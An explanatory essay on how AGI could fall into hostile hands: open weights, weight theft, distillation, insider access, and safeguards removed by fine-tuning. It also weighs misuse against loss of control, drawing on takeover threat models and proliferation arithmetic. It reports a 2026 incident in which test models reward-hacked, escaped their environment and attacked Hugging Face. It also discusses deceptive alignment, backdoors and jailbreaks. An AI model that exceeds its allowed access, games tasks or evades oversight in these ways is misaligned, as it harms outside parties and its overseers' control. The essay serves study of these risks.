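# Preventing misuse of AGI by unfriendly humans: access control, secrecy and the proliferation problem

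## What does it mean for AGI to fall into the wrong hands?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. It could do great harm through misuse, where people deliberately use it to cause harm, or through loss of control, where the system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it in ways they cannot readily stop. AGI falls into the wrong hands when someone who intends harm gains access to it. That person could steal the system, but they may also simply open an account or already work for the company that built it.

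Definitions of AGI differ in how capable a system must be. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) requires performance at or above the human level in a wide variety of domains, including new ones. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at the AI developer Google DeepMind, 2025) plans for a system that matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The choice of definition matters less for misuse, because a hostile user only needs the system to be good at one harmful task, and it may reach that point well before it can do everything else.

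### One model, two users

The same AI model can help or harm depending only on its user's purpose. A hospital technician could use a model that detects security flaws in software to find and fix those in the hospital's systems. An extortionist could use the same model to break into those systems and lock the patient records until the hospital pays. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, give flaw-finding software as an example of dual-use technology, which has both beneficial and harmful uses. They doubt that researchers can simply avoid producing systems that somebody could use to cause harm.

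The extortionist is committing misuse. If the technician asked for a routine check and the model broke into other hospitals' computers and hid its tracks so that nobody could shut it down, that would be loss of control. Alignment, the effort to make an AI system pursue the goals its designers or users intend, addresses loss of control but does not by itself address misuse, because a model that faithfully serves whoever is using it will serve the extortionist too.

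The model consists mainly of its weights, a very large set of numbers that training has adjusted until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model. Compute, the processing power those chips supply, is needed both to train models and to run them.

Developers offer models in two main ways. A hosted model stays on the developer's computers, so the technician sends the hospital's code over the internet and receives a list of flaws without ever holding the weights. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, so the hospital could run it on its own computers, adapt it to its equipment, and keep confidential material in the building. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists such private use, independent auditing, and less dependence on a few companies among the benefits of open weights.

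A host can monitor use, limit how many requests a customer makes, close accounts, update safeguards or withdraw the model altogether. Safeguards are measures that make a model harder to misuse, such as training it to refuse certain requests or filtering its output. As *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* points out, the developer loses all of these controls over a copy once somebody has downloaded it. The new holder can remove the safeguards by fine-tuning, which is a short round of further training, and pass the result on without the developer knowing. There are intermediate arrangements, such as releasing a model only to approved applicants. But Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, puts the critical boundary at public download, because no developer can reverse it.

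### Who the hostile actors are

Intentions vary widely. Shah and colleagues observe that people already using AI for attacks often want money or reputation, and that most publicly known cases involve manipulating information, such as impersonating someone in a scam call. Others want casualties, political control or military advantage. Resources vary at least as much. Zhang lists six attributes to check: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, money, and time horizon.

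Lone individuals usually score low on most of these, though some are skilled. An amateur who wants to attack the hospital may not know how to exploit a software flaw even after the model has identified one.

Criminal and terrorist groups can divide the work among their members and pay for tools. A criminal gang that attacks a hospital treats it as one source of income among thousands, so it cares about the cost of each attack. A terrorist group may want the damage itself, in which case paying a ransom would not stop it.

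States have intelligence services and large budgets, and they can spend years on a single target. They may also use these resources against their own citizens. Brundage and colleagues note that surveillance tools can be used to catch terrorists or to oppress ordinary people, and that the two uses sometimes differ only in degree.

Insiders at a developer need little money or infrastructure because their position already gives them access that outsiders must work to get. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) describes employees and contractors who may misuse internal models or steal copies of them, sometimes in collusion with outsiders. The developer's leaders are also insiders, and could use AGI to seize power.

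These distinctions affect what a safety test can establish. Zhang recounts that in February 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. This assessment concerns the model's use by a particular kind of actor, and leaves open what the same model would do for an amateur with no laboratory. A test that does not specify the attacker is therefore hard to interpret.

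### Six routes to a dangerous capability

The easiest way to misuse an AGI is as an ordinary user of a public service. An extortionist could open an account, claim to be a hospital technician, and ask for a list of security flaws. The request may look exactly like an honest one. But the extortionist gets only the answers that the service's safeguards fail to block, and the host can close the account if it notices a pattern of misuse.

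Open release removes those obstacles for everybody at once. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore proposes that developers judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced actor could extract from it through fine-tuning, rather than by how it behaves at release. A model safe enough as a hosted service could fail that test. The stakes depend partly on how capable open-weight models are, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the advanced ones only several months behind the leading proprietary models. Running a model still takes chips, but probably too few to reveal who is using them. *The Closing Window* (2026) considers it very likely that a catastrophically dangerous model could run on a computer cluster that no authority monitors.

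A developer that keeps its weights private may still lose them to theft. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), such weights attract everyone from amateur hackers to nation-states, and the thief, unlike the developer, has no reputation or business to protect. The report found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but a competent spy would leave no public record. Stolen weights would also be hard to recover. If only a small group held the copy, authorities might stop it from spreading, but *The Closing Window* warns that verifying this would be extremely difficult.

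An actor who cannot steal a model may imitate it by distillation, which means training another model on its outputs so that the new model gains some of the original's abilities. Brundage and colleagues outlined a closely related attack in 2018, in which an attacker sends a remote system a long series of inputs and infers its parameters from the outputs. Distillation requires access to the service, plus the compute and skill to train a model, which puts serious versions of it beyond most individuals.

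Developing AGI independently requires far more resources. Ideas spread easily. By 2018, according to Brundage and colleagues, other researchers were reproducing many new algorithms within days or weeks. Powerful hardware is much harder to get, which for now limits independent development to rich states and large companies, but this may not last. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) expected growing computing power to bring AI within reach of nations that defied a ban, then of factions, and eventually of "a lone hacker in a basement".

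Finally, someone may control the system from inside the company that develops it. An insider does not have to defeat the safeguards that outsiders face, and may have access to versions without them. For example, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* mentions "helpful-only" variants, which developers use in testing to measure a model's raw abilities. A state can gain inside access by recruiting an employee or ordering the company to cooperate.

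| Route | Lone individual | Criminal or terrorist group | State | Insider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use of a public service | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Open release | Yes, with enough compute | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Theft of weights | Rarely | The most skilled groups | Yes | Yes |
| Distillation | On a small scale | Well-funded groups | Yes | Rarely needs it |
| Independent development | No | Not at present costs | Rich states | Not alone |
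| Control from inside | No | By recruiting an insider | By recruitment or compulsion | Yes |

The table is a rough guide, and falling costs will move some of its entries, but it shows why no single measure will be enough. A lone individual depends mostly on what developers choose to offer, so a developer's decisions can make a large difference, whereas a rich state can try every route. Brundage and colleagues similarly judged in 2018 that limits on the spread of AI code were unlikely to succeed fully, because compliance would be imperfect and well-resourced actors could turn to espionage. They were more hopeful about limiting the risk from less capable actors, given more secure systems, careful disclosure of findings and better-informed policymakers.

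*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists measures that correspond fairly closely to the routes. Protecting weights guards against theft, and keeping algorithmic insights secret slows independent development. Limiting open release stops people from freely downloading models. Structured access limits ordinary use by letting people use a model under set conditions without giving them its weights. The list also includes two ideas that are more experimental: models that run only on particular hardware and models that resist fine-tuning. Authorities could go further and stop anyone from training a dangerous model.

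### How misuse became a subject of its own

Early writing on the safety of advanced AI dealt mainly with the machine's own goals. Yudkowsky defined "Friendly AI" as the production of actions that benefit humans and do not harm them, in systems advanced enough to make real-world plans. Hostile people entered his argument indirectly. He opposed both regulation and "relinquishment", or giving up a technology altogether, because he thought a ban would give the advantage to nations or factions less likely to make their AI friendly. He worried less that such a faction would use a working AI for evil than that it would build an AI dangerous to everyone.

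Yudkowsky proposed preventing misuse by giving the machine a conscience. A Friendly AI working in nanotechnology would help with defences but flatly refuse to develop weapons. Today's developers train models to refuse harmful requests, which is a modest version of the same idea. This safeguard fails once someone has the weights and can train the refusals away.

Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey of proposals first appeared as a 2013 technical report. In his online announcement, *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, Sotala said the report had 82 pages and more than 250 references, and covered at least every major kind of proposal. In the published version, Sotala and Yampolskiy acknowledge that AGI might give overwhelming military, economic or political power to whoever controls it, and that its owners could use it to plan a political takeover. But they focus on AGIs that behave harmfully even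 though their owners mean well. The restrictions they discuss are therefore mostly meant to stop people from building an unsafe AGI, and would only incidentally keep a working one from hostile users.

Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey covers several proposals for restricting AGI research. Yampolskiy had earlier proposed review boards, modelled on those for medical research, with powers ranging from supervising a project to banning it. Another author wanted an international treaty under which experts would decide when AGI research had become worrying enough for states to regulate or suspend it. Others suggested mass surveillance, outlawing AGI, or limiting the power of computer chips. Sotala and Yampolskiy supported regulation, though they were unsure what form would work. They rejected broad bans as unviable because they knew of no general, multi-use technology that humanity had given up for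 good.

Secrecy gets much less attention as a remedy. It has no entry in the table that sums up the proposals, and the closest proposal is a provision in the treaty plan for oversight of scientific publications. Secret development comes up mainly as an obstacle to enforcement. Several authors thought a country could pursue AGI unnoticed more easily than nuclear weapons, while Sotala and Yampolskiy replied that cutting-edge research tends to need large investments, which inspectors might detect. Some contributors to the debate argued for developing safe AGI openly, as open-source software.

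The 2018 report by Brundage and colleagues made misuse a subject in its own right. It grew out of a workshop at Oxford in February 2017 that brought AI researchers together with experts on cybersecurity, drones and counterterrorism. The report explicitly distinguishes the intentional use of AI to harm others from the unintended harm that AI safety researchers studied. It covers threats to computers, physical safety and politics, but only from technology that existed or seemed plausible within five years, so AGI is largely outside its scope.

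The report's central argument is that AI can reduce the human work an attack requires. For example, spear phishing, in which an attacker sends a fraudulent message tailored to one victim, works better than mass mailing, but somebody has to research each target and write convincingly. If an AI system does that work, more people can attempt the attack, each of them can do so more often, and they can target victims who previously weren't worth the effort. The report also raises the possibility of "central access", essentially the hosted model, in which customers use an AI service without seeing its technical details.

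In 2025, Shah and colleagues again addressed misuse and the machine's own behaviour in one plan, which distinguishes four areas of risk. In misuse, the user is the adversary. In misalignment, which includes loss of control, the AI system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. Mistakes are harms that the system did not know it would cause, as when the hospital's model recommends a repair that unexpectedly takes the patient records offline. Structural risks arise from interactions among many people, organisations and systems, where changing any one of them would not have prevented the harm. These areas can overlap. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help copy its weights out of the developer's computers. The paper concentrates on misuse and misalignment, and separates them because bad human actors and bad AI actors call for different countermeasures.

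Its main strategy against misuse is to block access to dangerous capabilities. The developer first tests whether a model could enable severe harm, since restrictions are costly and hinder honest users. If it could, the developer trains it to refuse harmful requests, monitors its use, and may reserve it for approved customers. The developer must also protect the weights, because a thief can often remove the other safeguards by fine-tuning. AI can also strengthen society's defences, for instance by repairing the hospital's software before an attacker reaches it.

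The strategy rests on a narrow definition of misuse. Shah and colleagues count only what a user does against the developer's intent, which is natural for a company planning its own precautions but excludes a developer that itself sets out to do harm. Brundage and colleagues include any use of AI by an individual or organisation to undermine the security of others, so their definition covers a system's owner as well as someone who steals it.

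## Are hostile people or autonomous AI systems the greater danger?

On present evidence, misuse is more likely than loss of control and will probably cause serious harm sooner, but loss of control could do more damage and be harder to undo. These judgements don't produce a single ranking, because experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is and because either danger can lead to the other. A hostile user may release a system that nobody can bring back under control, or an uncontrolled system may recruit hostile people.

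### How the two dangers compare

Recorded incidents are the most direct evidence of how likely each danger is, and many involve misuse. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) compares the risks that developers and researchers write about with the harms in a database of real incidents. Malicious use made up over 22% of the recorded harms, but only 17% of the risks raised by researchers and 4% of those raised by developers. In one case, scammers used deepfakes (fabricated videos of people) to take thousands of dollars from Canadian immigrants. These counts are a poor guide to the risk of catastrophe, though, because such a database would count a scam and a pandemic as one entry each.

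Loss of control has almost no record of this kind, so estimates of its likelihood rest mainly on argument. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some experts consider it implausible, while others think it likely enough to deserve attention given how severe it could be. They disagree about what future systems will be able to do, how those systems will tend to behave, and how people will deploy them.

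When each danger arises depends on how much ability it requires of the system. Misuse requires only one dangerous skill, because the user supplies the motive, the plan and some of the missing skills. A system acting alone has to supply all of these, and to take over it would also have to defeat every attempt to stop it. Smaller losses of control require much less ability, as an incident in July 2026 showed.

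At their worst, hostile people with AGI and autonomous AI systems are about equally dangerous, since either could cause human extinction or permanent rule by a person or AI system that people cannot remove. Society can still respond to most less severe misuse by arresting the attacker and repairing the flaw. But nobody can recall published model weights, and a dictator with AGI might never lose power.

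Whether loss of control is reversible depends partly on the definition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term only where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible, so loss of control in this sense is nearly irreversible by definition. If the term also covers systems that their developers eventually manage to stop, a typical case could be much milder.

### The argument that misuse comes first

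The case for putting misuse first is that people could do serious harm with AI before any system could overpower humanity by itself. AI improves in steps, and each step soon reaches many users. For example, OpenAI restricted DALL-E so that users could not make pornography or pictures of famous people, but when the open-weight Stable Diffusion appeared in 2022, people quickly used it to make both. If more dangerous abilities spread the same way, somebody will do such harm with a system well short of AGI.

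Suppose, for illustration, that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving the years in which people misuse increasingly capable systems, and that misaligned AGI would then carry a 15% chance of catastrophe. The 15% applies only if humanity survives the misuse, so the overall chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AGI is 0.8 × 0.15, or 12%, compared with 20% for one from misuse.

This arithmetic works only if the early misuse ends humanity or at least stops AGI development. Otherwise, misuse can come first without being the larger danger. An attack that killed 100,000 people would be horrific, but most AI laboratories would survive it, and the later risk would remain close to its full 15%.

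One possible reply is that a hostile user could tell each new model to make itself as capable as possible and then destroy humanity. A model with those instructions would presumably attempt this earlier than one asked to manage a supply chain. But it would still need nearly all the abilities required for an unprompted takeover, so the two dangers might arrive at almost the same time.

Another argument is that preventing misuse would also prevent loss of control, because a system that refuses to do harm even when a cunning adversary commands it would surely not do harm unprompted. That is probably right, but it understates the difficulty. Developers would have to deal with malicious users and also solve the alignment problem, which is to make the system's own behaviour reliable. Screening customers would not stop a model from misbehaving when its users are honest.

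The order in which the two dangers arrive matters most for deciding what to work on now. There is a strong case for spending money and attention on a danger that is already here. But if alignment research takes many years, postponing it until misuse is under control could leave too little time to finish it.

In *ASI existential risk* (2025), Nielsen gives a reason to worry about human use that does not depend on timing. Nielsen argues that the fundamental danger of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is that it will confer raw power and make dangerous technologies easier to create. Nielsen considers it secondary whether a "rogue" system escapes control, and thinks that many people who find the rogue scenario implausible wrongly dismiss the whole danger along with it. This argument would hold even if every system obeyed its user perfectly. How much it should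 worry anyone today depends on how much AI helps an attacker, which researchers can measure.

### The argument that loss of control is worse

In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and had recently joined OpenAI's board, gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. He opened by saying he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots" on Earth as humans do now, and anyone who wanted to stop them, including Donald Trump, would be as ineffective as an ordinary person trying to stop the US military. Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during the transition, or soon afterwards if humans could not keep the environment habitable.

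Field (2026) reported on the lectures for Forbes Australia in *'Sock puppets'*. Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer who organises them, handed over to Christiano, and both warned about the alignment problem and how fast time is running out to make AI safe.

Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10%, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. In an interview with Patel (2026), published as *Paul Christiano*, he gave a one-in-three chance that, without any slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. He also thought that no single current approach had better than even odds of letting people control it. These judgements carry weight because Christiano has worked on the problem for years, including as head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, but they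 are one person's, and other specialists would give far lower figures.

In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) describe the usual argument for why an AI system might try to take over, called instrumental convergence. Power and resources help with almost any goal, so a system with a goal its designers did not intend would have a reason to gain power and to stop people from interfering or changing its goal. If it were capable enough to dominate humanity, it would have both a reason to take over and the ability to do so.

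Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider two objections. In the first, the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin doubts that extreme power would usually serve a goal better than a moderate amount. He argues that disempowering humanity has drawbacks and that a specialised method may work better than general power-seeking. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that the drawbacks would be small for a vastly superior system, and that it could seek power alongside its more direct methods. They also expect developers to build systems with open-ended goals, which have no limit in time or space, and more power nearly always helps achieve such goals.

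The other objection is that AGI may not pursue any single goal consistently, because training might instead give it habits triggered by different situations. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that anything worth calling AGI would be able to plan, and so could notice that power is useful. Even habits could include dangerous power-seeking if training had rewarded it. They accept that systems driven by habits or limited goals may be less inclined to extremes, and call the whole argument credible rather than established.

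A more optimistic argument is that powerful creatures often cooperate with, avoid or ignore others with different goals. People protect bees, avoid jellyfish and rarely think about plankton, and a misaligned AGI might treat humans in one of these ways. But indifference would not guarantee human safety, since people have also wiped out many species without meaning to. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that humans need very specific conditions to flourish, so most goals that ignored human interests would be bad for us. They compare building a misaligned AGI to awaiting superintelligent aliens who might be peaceful but whose intentions nobody knows, a risk few people would want to take.

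An AI takeover might be worse than ordinary misuse because no person would remain in charge. People can often bargain with a hostile group, deter it or wait for its leaders to die, and its members need food and breathable air like everyone else. None of this is necessarily true of an AI system. Some philosophers add that even a kind AI ruler would leave people unfree, like well-treated pets, because it could interfere in their lives whenever it chose. That is a good reason to reject AI rule, but it applies equally to human dictators, however kind.

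### The Hugging Face incident

*How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) describes how, in July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring how well the models could exploit vulnerable software. The models hacked the infrastructure around the test, escaped from it and attacked Hugging Face. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced an unusually automated cyberattack, which it reported to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July. The breach was serious, but its immediate consequences were limited.

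OpenAI at first saw the Hugging Face incident mainly as a security problem. It later concluded, in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. The main cause was a highly capable research model that OpenAI used only internally. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also discusses reward hacking (gaming the measure used to score a task), unauthorised communication on a message board, and difficult tasks that gave the models no safe way to stop.

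People were also partly at fault. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs in the weeks before the breach. Its models had already been exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their testing environments.

Booth notes that observers called this the first real-world case of loss of control. It fits the broad sense of the term, since the models acted against OpenAI's intentions and OpenAI did not stop them in time. But it falls well short of the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and even further short of what Christiano means by a takeover.

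The incident matters to the comparison with misuse mainly because it weakens the argument from timing. The models did not need to be generally superior to humans or have any ambition to rule. They had a hard task and enough skill to try a forbidden shortcut. The incident also began inside the developer, with a model the public could not use, so no check on customers would have prevented it. An expert quoted in CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* said more broadly that events inside frontier AI companies now clearly affect everyone outside them.

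The incident does not show how often such things will happen or whether they will grow into catastrophes. It also does not make misuse look less dangerous, because a model that can break into a company while trying to pass a test could presumably do the same for a criminal who asked, if its safeguards failed.

### Would a human takeover be worse?

Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025) leans towards the view that the world would be worse off if a human took it over than if an AI did. Many people would prefer a human ruler, on the grounds that a human at least shares some of our values. The paper is a rough research note, and its author is less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions.

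The argument starts from how people and AI systems acquire their values. Evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty, and people still benefit from bad behaviour that nobody notices. Developers can watch an AI system much more closely during training and reward it for being honest, kind and open-minded. According to the note, current models already live up to human moral standards better than most humans do.

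The relevant comparison is between the people and the AI systems that would actually seize power, and both are likely to be worse than the average of their kind. The gap could be larger for AI systems, because people's values vary within a fairly familiar range, whereas future AI systems' values are much less certain and could be very bad.

This can reverse the ranking, as in this invented example. People's and AI systems' values are scored on a scale where higher is better, and both sets of scores follow a normal curve. People average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, while AI systems average 1 with a standard deviation of 2. If only those scoring below −1 would seize power, about 16% of each group would do so. Those people would average −1.5 and those AI systems −2.1, so the AI systems that took over would be worse even though AI systems in general were better.

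Forethought gives reasons to doubt that the selection is so strong. Whether an AI system seizes power may depend less on how good its goals are than on whether it accepts limits and correction. A takeover would show that training had failed to make the system accept them, but it might still have absorbed decent values. Humans willing to seize the world may be unusually narcissistic, callous and manipulative. Some people are also sadistic or vengeful, which an AI system seems less likely to be. An AI ruler would probably also make fewer disastrous mistakes. However, a human ruler could become kinder once secure, and could ask AI for advice.

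The note identifies a serious weakness in its own case, which assumes that future training will resemble the training that made today's chatbots pleasant. More and more training uses automatically scored tasks, which reward productivity and success. Systems trained this way might care about finishing tasks efficiently and use the future for something with little value to humans. The Hugging Face incident, a year and a half after the note appeared, makes this worry more concrete because the models involved were pursuing success on a hard task at other people's expense.

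The comparison also leaves out how likely each kind of takeover is. Someone could agree that a human takeover would be worse and still put most effort into preventing an AI takeover, if that seemed much more likely. The comparison supports only the limited conclusion that keeping a human in charge does not by itself make the outcome good, so misuse by a sufficiently powerful person is not necessarily the milder danger.

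### When people hand the harm over to AI

Richard Ngo would abandon the distinction between misuse and misalignment. In the talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, based on research done at OpenAI, Ngo argues that the distinction made sense while AI systems were tools that people operated. As they become agents that pursue tasks with little supervision, a hostile user will tell the system what to achieve and let it work. The process could then look identical to one that an AI system had started by itself.

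In the Hugging Face incident, the company saw an automated attack and called the police. It would have done the same if a criminal gang had sent the models, and it would have had the same intrusion to contain.

Ngo points to technical work that addresses both dangers. Monitoring a user's conversations requires much the same equipment as monitoring an AI system's behaviour. A model that pretends to be aligned until the right moment resembles a model with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that someone has planted to change its behaviour. In both cases researchers look for rare inputs that radically change the model's behaviour. An AI system sending another a concealed message that makes it misbehave is similar to a person jailbreaking a model by wording a request to get past its safeguards.

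Ngo thinks that the kind of actor matters more for governance than whether a person or an AI started the harm. States have probably built most of the worst biological weapons, although people often discuss these weapons as something terrorists might build with an open-weight model. The terrorist threat suggests restricting release. A state's weapons programme, however, will have capable AI whether or not anyone publishes the weights, and open models might then help everyone else to defend themselves. Likewise, a misaligned model alone on a remote server is a very different problem from one that a major military has deployed widely.

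Ngo therefore proposes the term "misaligned coalitions" for groups of humans and AIs that try to grab power illegitimately. A coalition might be a terrorist group or a law-breaking corporation, and outsiders may not need to know whether its humans or its AIs are in charge. People who fear small coalitions worry that AI will spread too widely, while those who fear large ones worry that too few people will control it. Ngo wants a common framework partly to keep these concerns from splitting AI safety into opposing political camps.

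This is persuasive for detecting and containing an attack, but less so for preventing one. The threat of prison may deter a human, but there is little reason to expect it to deter a model. Verifying customers' identities can keep a known terrorist from using a service, but it cannot help if the model misbehaves while serving a verified hospital. Making a model more obedient reduces the danger from the model itself but may increase the danger from hostile users. The distinction therefore remains useful wherever the remedy depends on whether the person or the model has the bad intention.

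### What happens when more people have AGI?

Both dangers increase with the number of people who have AGI. Suppose, for illustration, that *n* people or groups have it, and that each has the same chance *p* of using it to cause a catastrophe in a given year. If their choices are independent, the chance that none of them does so is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is instead each developer's chance of losing control of its system, the same formula gives the chance that at least one of them does.

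| Illustrative event | Chance for each | Number | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic misuse by a holder in one year | 0.01% | 10 | 0.1% |
| | 0.01% | 1,000 | 9.5% |
| | 0.01% | 10,000 | 63% |
| Loss of control by a developer | 5% | 1 | 5% |
| | 5% | 3 | 14% |
| | 5% | 10 | 40% |

With few holders, the total risk is almost exactly *n* times *p*. With 10,000 holders that product would be 100%, but the true figure is 63% because some years would have two or more catastrophes and others none. More years raise the risk in the same way as more holders, so a thousand holders over ten years also produce a 63% chance.

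On these figures, proliferation raises both risks. If the 5% also refers to one year, the risk of misuse from about 1,500 holders would equal the risk of losing control from three developers. Both probabilities are invented, and changing either would change that number a lot, so the calculation cannot show which danger is greater. But it shows that a tiny chance of misuse per person can add up to a serious risk when many people have access, and that even a few developers may be too many if each is careless.

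Developers' failures may not be independent, because developers use similar methods and a flaw in one system may be present in all of them. In the extreme case where they all fail or all succeed together, ten developers create the same 5% risk of a failure as one. But if a failure did occur, no developer would have a working system with which to help. With three developers, the chance that all of them fail is about one in 8,000 if their failures are independent, and 5% if they are perfectly linked.

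Outside events can also raise every developer's risk at once. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) suggests that armed conflicts short of war between great powers could make people more likely to deploy misaligned systems in haste and give them risky powers, and could make problems harder to detect and correct. The paper acknowledges that it has less evidence for these mechanisms than for its arguments about escalation and terrorism. Suppose that each of ten developers has a 2% risk in peacetime and a 20% risk during a conflict, and that conflict occurs one time in six. Each developer's average risk is still 5%, but that average obscures a total risk of 18% in peacetime and 89% during a conflict.

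Holders of AGI would also differ in the risk they pose. The first ten might be companies with security teams, whereas the next 10,000 could include a few people who wanted AGI for an attack. More developers may also mean that each one is less careful, because competitors in a race have a reason to skip safety tests. However, additional holders could use AGI to detect attacks and repair software, which would make each attempt less likely to succeed.

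The two dangers are also connected. In his interview with Patel, Christiano urged laboratories to pause work on algorithms until they could protect their weights and research secrets. Otherwise China could steal a superintelligence while it was still improving rapidly, and the laboratories would no longer be able to slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong. The theft would then increase the risk of losing control, whether or not the thief misused the system.

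*AGI in a vulnerable world* (Bergal, 2020) considers what would happen if a very large number of people could build unsafe AGI before anyone could build safe AGI. This is most likely if safe AGI is much harder to build than unsafe AGI and if progress depends more on software than on computing power. It is also more likely if individuals gain access to much more computing power and unsafe AGI needs only a straightforward extension of existing methods. Organisations would also have to be bad at keeping their software secret, either because their security is poor or because someone extorts the information from researchers.

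Bergal based this on the state of machine learning in 2020. Large organisations made most advances, but smaller teams were close behind and could reproduce impressive results with far fewer resources. Researchers expected openness, so a company that became secretive might find it harder to recruit them. Bergal was unsure whether the scenario was distinct or neglected and asked readers for their views, though most discussion at the time seemed to concern races among a few actors.

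In this scenario, the distinction between hostile people and autonomous AI matters less than usual, because some of the many builders would want to do harm and others would mean well but lose control of their systems. Bergal also describes a related case in which someone builds safe AGI first, but it cannot defend the world against unsafe systems that others build soon afterwards. She suggests investing heavily in information security and secrecy, which would reduce both dangers by keeping the number of builders small.

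Frontier AI has so far depended more on compute than the scenario assumes, which is evidence against the scenario. But a person who can download a capable open-weight model does not have to train one, so the scenario could still happen through copying even if building AGI from scratch remains expensive.

### Does alignment help hostile users?

Keeping AGI in few hands reduces both dangers, but making it more obedient may reduce the danger from autonomous systems while increasing the danger from hostile people. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe this trade-off for a system much better than humans at virtually every kind of intellectual work, which is a more demanding definition of AGI than most. Such a system may take over if it is misaligned, but if it reliably does what its operators want, they may use it to dominate everyone else. A would-be dictator cannot carry out a long plan with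 a system that keeps pursuing its own goals, so the plan depends on somebody having solved much of the alignment problem.

They do not think the conflict is inevitable. Much depends on whom the system serves. If it is aligned with one company or user, it may give no weight to the interests of everyone else. A system aligned with every being whose interests matter morally would give proper weight to all of them, so it would refuse to help one person subjugate the rest.

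Alignment also comes in degrees. A system might be aligned well enough that it does not try to take over, yet not follow orders closely enough to carry out a tyrant's plans. Partial alignment could also leave the risk of takeover almost unchanged while making the system obedient enough to carry out a single devastating attack.

Another possibility is to fix the system's goals at one moment, which Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call static alignment. Under dynamic alignment, the system's goals keep changing to match those of its operators. Suppose a government builds a system to protect an election, then loses and decides to stay in power anyway. A dynamically aligned system would help it do so, while a statically aligned one might not. But a statically aligned system could also become misaligned as its operators' legitimate wishes changed. In principle, developers could also build systems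 that follow limited habits instead of making plans, or give systems goals with firm limits in scope and time.

Current techniques look less reassuring, because they give people finer control over what a model does, whether or not those people have good intentions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and further training pushes it towards the answers they prefer. Constitutional AI is similar, but an AI model supplies the ratings. Representation engineering changes a model's behaviour by altering patterns of activity inside it. "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" acknowledges that its method could make it easier to train harmful systems.

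The techniques require different levels of access. Anyone who can send a model requests can try to jailbreak it. Training it on new feedback requires fine-tuning access, and altering its internal activity normally requires the weights. The developer can do all three, and so can anyone who has stolen the model. A government could force a developer's staff to do them.

Developers usually train models to be helpful, honest and harmless. Helpfulness and honesty make a model more useful, including to an attacker who wants accurate technical advice. Harmlessness training is supposed to stop the model from assisting attackers, but users keep finding ways around this training, and a small amount of fine-tuning can remove its effect. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung therefore worry most about a system that is controllable enough to carry out complex plans but has weak resistance to misuse.

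An AGI with superhuman abilities and a firm goal of refusing harmful orders should be very hard to misuse. Few customers, however, want an assistant that resists their instructions, and many safety researchers want AGI to be corrigible, meaning that people can correct or redirect it. If an AGI lets its legitimate owners change its goals, a hostile owner may be able to change them too. But an AGI that refuses all such changes could be impossible to repair if its goals are wrong.

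Nielsen makes a related objection that much well-intentioned alignment work speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities. Both arguments should allow for the fact that companies would do much of this work even if no one cared about takeover, because they have strong commercial reasons to make their systems useful and obedient. The relevant question is how much misuse *additional* safety research enables, and that will vary by technique. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung examine only a few techniques and call their conclusion speculative. They do not recommend giving up on alignment, which could be worthwhile even if it always made misuse somewhat easier.

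They look instead for measures that reduce one risk without increasing the other. Robustness research, which aims to keep a system's behaviour stable under unusual or hostile inputs, could make jailbreaking harder without giving anyone new ways to steer the system. AI control, which aims to keep a system safe even if it is working against its overseers, also seems promising to them, as do social measures such as less competitive racing, independent risk assessments, clear liability for harm and checks on customers. They expect these social measures to do more against misuse than against a sudden takeover, because rules and institutions could do little to restrain a sufficiently powerful hostile system once it was loose.

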